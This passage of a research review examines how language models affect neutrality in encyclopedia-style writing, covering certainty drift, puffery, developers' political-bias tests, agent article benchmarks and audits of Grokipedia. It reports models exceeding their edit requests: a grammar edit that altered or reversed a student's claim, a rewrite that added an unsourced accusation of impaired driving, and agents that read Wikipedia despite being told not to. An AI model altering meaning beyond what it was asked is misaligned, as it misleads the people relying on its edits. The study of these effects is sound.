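An edit that moves an essay only a short distance on the map can still make an important change. One student wrote that "self-driving cars will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit changed this to "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" and added "in the near term". The word "will" was grammatically correct, and the student kept the original sentence in the second draft. In another essay, "One point to support" self-driving cars became "One strong argument in favor".

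Claude Haiku reversed a student's reasoning while correcting grammar. The student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, since the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model kept the conclusion but made it firmer by deleting "perhaps", and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

General revisions changed more. One essay opens with a group of friends who swerved into a tree on a windy, slippery road. GPT-5 mini's version attributes the accident partly to "impaired driving judgment, and a momentary lapse of attention", which the student had not said. In an article about a real crash, that would be an unsourced accusation against the driver. The model also added "studies estimate" to a statistic about human error that the student had given without mentioning any studies.

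In the second draft of that essay, the student moved to firm opposition to popularizing self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini's version moved toward the middle, recommending "cautious, phased adoption". Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models reoriented essays toward supporting the technology, but the full examples in their appendix show a milder change. GPT-5 mini revised two essays by students who were wary of self-driving cars, and all ten revisions stayed wary, although several added support for further development or testing.

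The paper's introduction also says that the models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional wording, but the increases in the detailed results are smaller. Positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed either by less than 5%. Adjectives rose by 57–90% in general revisions. These are still large changes, given that nobody had asked the models to make the text more emotional. Many sentiment scores subtract negative words from positive ones. They would miss much of the change in emotional wording because the two increases partly cancel out.

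Another large study seems to contradict this one. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish Reddit posts and scientific papers written before ChatGPT. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. But the rewriting cut the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This study used older models and different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. A similarity score for a whole text also changes very little when "will be" becomes "are likely to be", even though that edit changes the claim an encyclopedia is making.

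### Hedges added and hedges removed

Models don't always make text more cautious when they rewrite it, so editors can't look for only one kind of change. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies certainty distortion, which it defines as the likelihood that a rewrite does not preserve the source's degree of certainty. The models it tested distorted certainty systematically. In texts that explain science, most of the change came with the first rewrite, while in medical texts it accumulated as the model rewrote its own output. The medical result is more worrying for Wikipedia, because its articles go through many revisions. If several editors in turn ask a model to tidy the same paragraph, a "may" could become an "is" without any of them having read a new source.

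*SciZoom* (2026) found that in machine-learning abstracts, hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging fell in preprints on artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but rose in medical preprints on medRxiv. Both studies compare periods, so they can't separate the effect of models from changing fashions in each field. They also rely on word lists, which don't distinguish necessary hedges from unnecessary ones.

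Other studies find more of at least one kind of hedging in model-written text. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates genuine uncertainty from "performed" uncertainty, which displays hesitation without the grounds for it. The performed kind was about twice as dense in model text (0.114 on the paper's scale) as in text by human experts (0.057) or non-experts (0.058). *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models used more negations and adverbial clauses, which make sentences sound more qualified. Models asked to improve a human text also often removed its references. In an encyclopedia, that is worse than an unnecessary "possibly", because without the reference an editor can't quickly check how much certainty the source supports.

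Models may pull text toward a middle level of confidence, softening flat assertions and firming up tentative ones. This would explain most of these results, though nobody has tested it directly. GPT-5 mini changed "will be" to "likely to be", and Claude Haiku changed "perhaps America is not ready" to "America is not ready". If this explanation is right, the average amount of hedging in an article could stay the same while a model added hedges to settled facts and removed them from doubtful claims. A researcher could test this by writing the same claim at five levels of certainty, having a model polish each version and checking whether the levels of certainty converge.

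A judge model might not catch unwarranted changes in certainty. For *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote 504 scientific papers to sound more or less confident and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review them. All three gave lower scores to text with more hedging, and adding boosters (words that express confidence) to the hedged versions lowered the scores further. Reviewing a paper differs from judging neutrality, but anyone grading articles with such a model should check that it doesn't mark down hedges that the sources call for.

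### Inflated vocabulary

Editors complain more about promotional wording than about hedges. The best-known measurements of the vocabulary that models favour come from Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They adapted a method that epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths in a pandemic, and applied it to 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word they calculated two numbers:

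- *p*, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained the word.
- *q*, the share they would have expected if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued.

The ratio *p*/*q* highlights rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in about 14 times as many and "showcasing" in about 11. The difference *p* − *q* highlights common words. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

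Almost all the words that surged in 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. Earlier surges had involved words tied to subject matter, such as "ebola" and "lockdown".

By combining many such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. That figure estimates model use, and the share of puffed abstracts could be quite different. One of the two word sets behind it includes "crucial", but also "across", "within" and "additionally", which don't praise anything. Some of the abstracts they quote are clearly inflated, such as one that says grasping an "intricate interplay" is "pivotal for effective therapeutic strategies". The method also can't distinguish words written by a model from words a scientist picked up by reading model-written text.

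Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, knew exactly who had written what. They took thousands of human texts, gave each model a passage of about 500 words and asked it to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the output with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors, "intricate" 119 times and "underscore" 107 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. (It also appears in one of the heavy users' essays for Abdulhai and colleagues, which calls happiness "a tapestry woven from personal values".)

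Grammar may matter more for neutrality than vocabulary. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate. It is easy to add an opinion in a participial clause at the end of a sentence. In the invented sentence "The Veldry Dam opened in 1962, cementing its place in the region's history", the clause adds an unsourced judgment to a fact, and checking the sentence against a list of words of praise would probably not flag it. Wikipedia editors include such endings in their list of signs of machine writing.

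Reinhart and colleagues also found evidence about where the style comes from. Llama 3 has a base version, which simply continues a text, and an instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests. The base models wrote much more like people, so the style seems to come from the later training and not just from the text that the models first learned from. This is moderately good news for encyclopedias, because developers can change the later training more easily than that text. However, the comparison covers only Llama 3, because OpenAI has not released an untuned version of GPT-4o.

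Newer studies report similar findings in less detail. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of model-written text and 870 times in the human-written one. These are raw counts, so the comparison depends on the sizes of the collections. The phrase typically introduces a vague claim that an editor would find hard to disprove, such as "one of the most important dams in the country". *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) found that models instructed to make a text more persuasive used more comparative and superlative adverbs than people did. Because of that instruction, the result is only indirect evidence of what models do by default.

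None of these studies treated encyclopedia text as a separate category, and the figures from Kobak and Reinhart reflect models from 2024 or earlier. I don't expect models to keep overusing the same words. A developer can train a model to avoid "delve", but the model may still describe everything as important.

### The developers' tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias in their models. The results are the most prominent figures on model neutrality and would be easy to cite as evidence about encyclopedia text.

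Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers engage with the request equally well, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
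- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or words like "however".
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as roughly equal. Differences in set-up may have affected the ranking. The Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's own site, which included a request for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

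There is reason to be suspicious of the result, because Anthropic used its own model to grade Claude and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". But the ranking put two competitors slightly ahead of Claude, and Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions. It also repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

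The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. The graders had given different weight to sounding neutral and to treating the two sides equally.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks about 100 topics in five ways each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On border policy, the liberal extreme asks about "racist border militarization" and the conservative one says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, as the judge model, looked for five faults:

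- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than another where several views are legitimate;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions but more on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles political questions.

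Both tests were run on models that their developers have since replaced. In 2026, before the US midterm elections, Anthropic restated that it aims to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor.

Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who work outside the companies, instead measured slant by asking users what they perceived. The users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral. These findings don't refute the developers' results, because an answer can treat two sides equally and still seem slanted to most readers. They also don't show that the answers breach Wikipedia's policy, which doesn't judge neutrality by readers' impressions.

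### From chat answers to articles

A high even-handedness score shows that a model helps both sides equally well. Suppose one person asks for a persuasive essay in favour of the Veldry Dam and another asks for one on behalf of the displaced residents. A model that writes two equally eloquent essays gets the top score, even if both are full of loaded words. Encyclopedia editors could print neither essay, and they need a single article that gives each view the space its sources warrant. The test doesn't measure whether a model can judge how much space that is.

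The measure can reward false balance on questions with settled answers. Equally strong essays for and against the safety of a well-tested vaccine would count as even-handed, but an article that combined them would mislead readers about the evidence. Both developers recognize this problem in principle. Anthropic's guidelines call for multiple perspectives where consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalizes lopsided coverage only where there are several legitimate views. But the headline scores don't measure how well a model distinguishes settled questions from open ones. The measure of opposing perspectives has a similar weakness, because an "although" raises the score whether or not the sources contain a real objection.

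Both tests also concentrate on American politics, while most encyclopedia articles are about subjects such as villages, companies, footballers and beetles, where the usual danger is puffery. A model could treat Republicans and Democrats fairly and still exaggerate the importance of every company. Anthropic's test evaluates one answer to one short prompt at a time, so it can't detect slant in the order or emphasis of a long article.

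A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model gives one party three paragraphs and the other a few bullet points in a chat, there is little reason to trust it to write an article about either. A high score doesn't show how the model would choose its sources. OpenAI deliberately excluded answers that rely on web search, because finding and selecting sources involves separate systems. A model writing an encyclopedia article has to find and select sources first, and if it finds only the dam operator's press releases, careful wording will not make the article neutral.

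## Benchmarks of whole articles written by research agents

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations, so a test of its articles covers its choice of sources as well as its wording.

### STORM and its editors

An early system of this kind was STORM, which Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, built to write an article from nothing but a title. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now long out of date, and worked in five steps:

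1. The model named related topics, and the system fetched the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these the model devised five perspectives on the subject. The system added a sixth, devoted to basic facts.
2. For each perspective, the model played both parts in an interview. As the writer it asked a question. As the expert it turned the question into web searches and answered from the results, after a filter had removed sources that Wikipedia considers unreliable.
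3. The model drafted an outline from memory and revised it in light of the interviews.
4. It wrote each section from the sources that best matched the section's headings, with citations.
5. It cut repetition and wrote a summary for the top of the article.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 of STORM's articles with 20 by a simpler system that also searched the web. Two editors read each pair, and they preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons. They rated interest, organization, relevance, coverage and verifiability, but not neutrality. (The scale for interest gave top marks to "a compelling narrative", which a puffed article may find easier to supply.)

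In their written comments, seven of the ten editors said that STORM's articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", the most common complaint. One editor counted 17 uses of "significant" in the article on Lahaina, Hawaii. Another thought that the article on a Taylor Swift album was biased towards her. A third objected to a sentence about a film festival "highlighting the power of stories in reshaping narratives about communities". The editor granted that the source said this, but thought it read as promotional in Wikipedia's own voice.

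Shao and colleagues mainly blame the sources, since much of the web is promotional and the model copied its tone. The festival sentence fits that explanation. A reliability filter is little help, because an organizer's website can describe a festival accurately and still promote it. The 17 uses of "significant" seem more likely to come from the model itself, like the inflated vocabulary that Kobak and colleagues found in biomedical abstracts. Separating the two causes would require comparing each offending phrase with the source passage the model was using when it wrote the phrase.

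The editors' second most common complaint was that STORM connected unrelated facts. One commenter objected that it linked a typhoon to climate change when the sources had not. When Shao and colleagues checked the citations themselves, they found a sentence calling religion "the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina". The cited page discussed religion in Hawaii but never mentioned Lahaina, so a slanted source can't explain the error.

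### Slant carried over from sources

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of sources directly. They wrote 210 questions on 42 contested topics and assembled documents for a search program to draw on. They then added 588 documents that argued for only one side. Two people checked 252 of the added documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252.

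For each question, the program passed the five most relevant documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote a short answer using only those documents. GPT-5-mini scored each answer as 1 (in favour), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against). The average score is therefore the share of answers in favour minus the share against.

When the added documents made up 6% of the debate documents on a topic, the average moved to 0.12 or −0.13, depending on which side they took. At 19% it reached 0.37 or −0.33. These percentages make the documents' effect on the model seem stronger than it was, because the seven documents added per topic at the highest level were enough to fill all five places in the set the model read.

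The researchers also tried to correct the slant at that level:

| What the model received | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| The five most relevant documents | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| The same five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Two documents for, two against and one neutral | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The balanced five, with the instruction | 0.02 | 0.02 |

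Changing the source documents helped far more than asking the model for balance, because a model restricted to five documents can't report an argument that isn't in any of them. When given slanted sources, models from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta shifted in the same directions as Claude.

Supplying two documents for and two against would not suit every encyclopedia article. Yang and colleagues chose questions with no single accepted answer, and on a settled question the same mix would produce false balance. Their model also could not search for the missing side, whereas a research agent can.

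Research agents often present only one side of a debate. In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several commercial agents on 168 debate questions. It counted an answer as one-sided unless the answer contained at least one statement on each side. By that standard, the share of one-sided answers was 55% for GPT-5's research mode, 63% for You.com and Perplexity, 80% for Gemini and 95% for Copilot.

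These are poor results, because one sentence for the other side was enough to pass. But an answer that took no side also counted as one-sided, and the questions were leading. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A request for an article on renewable energy doesn't favor either side, so I expect articles to be one-sided less often.

The same study suggests that tone is an unreliable guide to balance. At most 20% of any agent's answers were both one-sided and strongly confident. Copilot's answers were the most one-sided, but none was strongly confident.

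### The Wiki Live Challenge

The benchmark in *Wiki Live Challenge*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of agents as encyclopedia writers. They had eleven agents write articles on 100 subjects and compared each article with Wikipedia's on the same subject.

All 100 Wikipedia articles were Good Articles, meaning that volunteers had reviewed them and found that they met fixed criteria, including neutrality. Wang and colleagues started with articles created between March and December 2025 because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They chose 100 with many references and a detailed structure from the 304 that had become Good Articles. They collected the agents' articles between 15 and 19 December 2025 and told the agents not to search or read Wikipedia.

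Because the benchmark uses new articles, it can't include subjects such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which Wikipedia has covered for more than two decades. Its subjects include parasitic ants, video games and music. It is therefore a better test of how agents handle ordinary subjects than of how they handle the disputes that the neutrality policy is best known for.

Wang and colleagues drew 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines: 21 for good writing, 8 for broad coverage and 10 for neutrality. Five of the neutrality criteria are the policy's main rules, on opinions, contested claims, facts, judgmental language and the support for each view. The other five ask whether an article:

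- represents viewpoints fairly, without editorial bias and with due weight;
- keeps minor aspects of the subject in proportion;
- describes fringe or pseudoscientific views as such and reports how experts have reacted to them;
- explains how beliefs and practices developed, as well as what motivates the people who hold them;
- avoids titles that combine alternative names, such as "Derry/Londonderry".

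Puffery is not among the ten neutrality criteria. The benchmark puts it under good writing, along with weasel words and editorializing, because the Good Article criteria put "words to watch" there. Going by the written criteria, an agent could call every subject "iconic" and lose few points for neutrality. Unlike most measures of neutrality, the benchmark covers weight, in the rule on support for each view and in the first three criteria listed above.

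### Parity with the human article

For each criterion, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the two articles and had to pick a winner. An agent's score is the percentage of comparisons it won, so 50 means its articles won as often as the human ones. With ten neutrality criteria and 100 subjects, a neutrality score of 54.2 means 542 wins out of 1,000.

The table also gives two factual measures. "Facts covered" is the share of the facts in the Wikipedia article that the agent's article contained, and "citations supported" is the share of cited statements that the cited page backed up. LangChain is an open-source framework that can run on different models.

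| Agent | Neutral | Well-written | Broad | Facts covered | Citations supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 54.2 | 51.0 | 59.9 | 21% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 60.8 | 67.1 | 29% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.7 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1 | 30.1 | 59.9 | 31% | 42% |
| OpenAI o3 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 45.8 | 25% | 57% |
| Grok | 24.3 | 27.5 | 35.8 | 21% | 61% |
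| Perplexity | 20.4 | 26.8 | 37.6 | 29% | 28% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 27.3 | 7% | 7% |
| Doubao | 16.1 | 16.0 | 31.1 | 23% | 37% |
| Tongyi | 11.6 | 10.9 | 30.3 | 23% | – |
| Deep Researcher | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6% | – |

Two agents came close to parity on neutrality, and the other nine were far behind. The most informative comparison is between the two LangChain entries, which used the same framework and differed only in the model. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the neutrality score from 19.4 to 54.2. The scores are for agents as of December 2025. Developers have since released stronger successors, which on this evidence I expect to score higher.

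At the other end, Deep Researcher's score of 1.9 is probably a poor measure of its bias, because Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped after a few searches and left its report incomplete.

The near-parity on neutrality looks less impressive given how few facts the agents covered. The most neutral agent covered only 21% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles, and no agent covered more than 31%. Some of the missing facts were probably trivial, and the agents may have included worthwhile facts that Wikipedia lacked. But an article that omits four-fifths of the reference article's facts could easily omit a whole point of view, and readers couldn't tell from its wording.

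About a third of the cited statements from the two leading agents also lacked support on the cited page. Wang and colleagues treat this figure as supplementary because paywalls and misplaced citations caused some of the failures. But an editor who can't find a claim in its source can't check whether the article states it with the right certainty.

### How far to trust the neutrality scores

Across the eleven agents, neutrality scores have a correlation of 0.94 with scores for good writing, but only 0.44 with scores for facts covered. Better models may do better at both neutrality and prose, or the judge may have formed a general impression of each article and applied it to every criterion.

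Deep Researcher's results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. The criterion about combined titles can hardly distinguish two articles on the same assigned subject, yet the judge had to pick a winner. Random picks would have given Deep Researcher about 50 wins in 100 contests on that criterion alone, but it won a total of 19 across all ten criteria. The judge seems to have awarded even irrelevant criteria to the article it favored overall. The prompt may have encouraged this by requiring verdicts on all the criteria in a category at once.

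A forced choice also doesn't measure how much the articles differ. One article loses even if both are perfectly neutral, and the score doesn't distinguish a slightly hedged article from a highly promotional one. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, judges instead rated each article on a scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor", which allows ties and shows the direction of a slant.

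For the criteria about weight, the judge had no independent way to determine which article gave each view its due, because it received the two articles but not the literature on the subject. If only one article mentioned a controversy, the judge could detect the difference but not determine whether the controversy deserved a mention.

The scores also have a margin of error, which would be about 3 points for a score near 50 if all 1,000 verdicts were independent. But verdicts on the same article probably tend to agree, and if they always did, the margin would be about 10 points. Scores of 54.2 and 46.1 could therefore be consistent with exact parity, but 27.7 could not.

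To validate the judge, Wang and colleagues had people with PhD-level education apply the 39 criteria to ten pairs of articles. The judge agreed with them on 84% of the 390 verdicts, compared with 81% for GPT-5 and 74% for GPT-5-mini. The right baseline is the score of a judge that always picks Wikipedia, rather than 50%, because agents won only about 29% of all the contests in the benchmark. Such a judge would have agreed with the annotators about 71% of the time if the ten pairs were typical and the annotators favoured Wikipedia as often as Gemini did. Only 100 of the 390 verdicts concerned neutrality, and the researchers don't report agreement on those separately or say how often the annotators agreed with one another.

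Three further problems could have affected particular scores:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro judged articles by itself and by Gemini 3 Pro, and judge models can favour text like their own. This may have helped Gemini 3 Pro, but it can't explain why LangChain with GPT-5 came first on neutrality. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed its own articles fourth.
- The annotators saw each pair in random order, but the researchers don't say whether the judge did. If the Wikipedia article always came first, any preference for the first or second position would have shifted every agent's score in the same direction.
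- Some agents read Wikipedia despite the instruction. The share of statements citing the very article they were supposed to match was 34% for Perplexity, 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.1% for LangChain with GPT-5. The researchers removed these statements before measuring facts covered, but describe no such step for the neutrality comparison.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 46.1 is hard to interpret because some of its article's balance may have come from the human-written Wikipedia article. But reading Wikipedia didn't guarantee a good score, since Perplexity read it the most and scored 20.4.

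I would trust the benchmark to broadly separate the two strong agents from the nine weak ones, but not to show which of the top two was more neutral or whether either matched Wikipedia's editors on due weight.

### Articles written from memory

Another way to study a model's contribution is to take away its sources. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a DeepSeek-V3 model and Llama 3.3 70B write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. They checked the facts in a sample, but say that their method does not measure neutrality and that an accurate article can still be "editorially unbalanced".

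One test examined whether the articles could be slanted on purpose. The models wrote about the same subjects under left-leaning, conservative and scientific-neutral instructions, and a program counted words from 24 lists. Of 648 comparisons, 37 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles had 5.6 more critical words, such as "exploitation" and "plunder", per 1,000 words than the conservative ones.

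The slant affected content and structure as well as vocabulary. In articles on the US civil rights movement, the left-leaning version mentioned Malcolm X more often, and the conservative version Lincoln and Congress. GPT-5-mini's versions also had almost no section headings in common.

Factual accuracy hardly changed. Among claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, the share supported differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two versions by the same model on the same topic. Fact-checking would have missed the slant almost entirely. This is a good reason not to treat a high citation score in a benchmark as evidence of neutrality.

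The word counts are a rough measure. In *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a demonstration of the project's website, the left-leaning article on the Malay people contains 13 words from the left-leaning lists and the neutral one contains 2. But the highlighted words include "kinship" and "rulers", which are hardly partisan. On civil rights, the neutral articles contained more "progressive" words than the conservative ones and more "conservative" words than the left-leaning ones. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to fuller coverage. That is plausible, but it means a high count can indicate either slant or thoroughness, much as "minimum wage" moves the slant index when an article merely covers the subject.

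The experiment shows that these models can slant an article when told to, but it doesn't measure which way they slant one without such an instruction. Running the same word lists on the neutral articles and on Wikipedia's articles about the same subjects would be a first step towards measuring that. Saeed and Razniewski compared the two encyclopedias for factual support and similarity of text, but not for framing.

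## Audits of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written largely by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. xAI copied some of the first articles from Wikipedia almost word for word and had Grok rewrite the others. Readers can't edit the articles but can suggest changes for Grok to review.

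### The case for Grokipedia

Musk's main argument is about sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* quotes a post in which he wrote that Wikipedia accepts "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source and so becomes an extension of it. The argument is worth taking seriously despite its wording, because the studies of Wikipedia's slant did not settle whether editors' choice of sources tilts its articles. A model that draws on a wider range of sources might write more neutral ones.

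Musk said Grokipedia's goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth" (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025, *What did Elon change?*). He also promised that it would far exceed Wikipedia in "breadth, depth and accuracy" (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*). Two of the site's critics, DiResta and Robertson (2026), say in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that it has many "well-structured and thorough articles".

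Grokipedia doesn't define neutrality, so auditors have had to supply their own definition, and nearly all of them use Wikipedia for comparison. A difference between the two encyclopedias doesn't show which one is slanted.

The text has also changed between audits. Version 0.2 replaced the launch version, 0.1, in November 2025. For the 1,394 politicians in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, the average article shrank from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. DiResta and Robertson dated a mass rewrite to 14 March 2026 and found no changes to any article between 24 April and early August. Updates resumed in September, and version 0.3 came out at the end of that month. Findings about the launch version may not describe what people read now.

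However, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, followed 69 articles on heavily edited subjects from November 2025 to September 2026 and found that their typical length hardly changed. Either Grok left the most prominent articles long, or the November copies already came from version 0.2.

### Copied and rewritten articles

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia, within three days of its launch. (Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the Wikimedia Foundation, but did this work independently.) Of these articles, 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia.

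To measure the overlap, the researchers cut each article into passages of about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), turned each passage into an embedding and compared it with the passages in Wikipedia's article. Identical passages score 1. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also copies. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India, for example, reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

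xAI did not choose at random which articles to rewrite. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, used logistic regression to predict two things about each Wikipedia page: whether the launch version of Grokipedia had a counterpart and, if so, whether Grok had rewritten it. Popularity was the best predictor of inclusion. With other features held constant, a page in the lowest of four bands for views had a 0.5% chance of appearing, and one in the highest band 83%.

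The best predictor that Grok had rewritten a Wikipedia page was a high number of references. Pages where editors had recently been undoing one another's changes were also more likely to be rewritten. Other things being equal, popular pages were less likely to be. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok had rewritten Wikipedia's best-rated articles, including Good Articles, far more often than its short and unfinished ones. Biographies and articles on politics, history and religion were mostly rewritten, while those on biology, computing and sport were mostly copied. Of 2,056 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice crediting Wikipedia, compared with 44% of all articles.

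Grokipedia therefore differed from Wikipedia mainly on subjects where neutrality is hardest and where Wikipedia's editors had already argued the most. An average over the whole launch version would mostly have measured Wikipedia's own prose.

Grokipedia's rewritten article on media bias in the United States described an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major news outlets. By Wikipedia's standard, that states a seriously contested claim as a fact. The Wikipedia article of the time wasn't neutral either. It used judgmental language in the encyclopedia's own voice, saying that when the public stopped paying for news, "the floodgates opened" to people without training.

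### What it cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias against it.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

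Length partly explains the last row, which looks the worst for Grokipedia. Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations, and an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. The most widely reported finding also involves a small share of citations. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, out of roughly 40 million citations, while Wikipedia cited neither site.

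Musk could fairly reply that the list reflects the judgments he objects to. The researchers therefore also used scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 21% of Grokipedia's. This won't persuade someone who also distrusts the outside raters. Most of the citations also went to sites that neither list covers.

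Other citations are hard to defend by any standard. Grokipedia cited 1,050 conversations with the Grok chatbot that people had shared on X, Musk's social network. In one, the user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The first section of his Grokipedia article included a point about a food contamination scandal from Grok's answer. The sentence is mild and may well be true. The problem is the weight it was given, because an answer to a request for dirt is not evidence of how much attention the literature on Verhofstadt pays to the scandal.

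Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the types of sources that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite, rather than how reliable those sources are. They chose 1,000 subjects from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, collected both encyclopedias' articles on each in September 2026, and used Gemini Flash 3.6 to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types.

| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
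| News | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Companies | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Charities, campaign groups and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| User-generated (posts, comments, personal blogs) | 1.4% | 6.6% |

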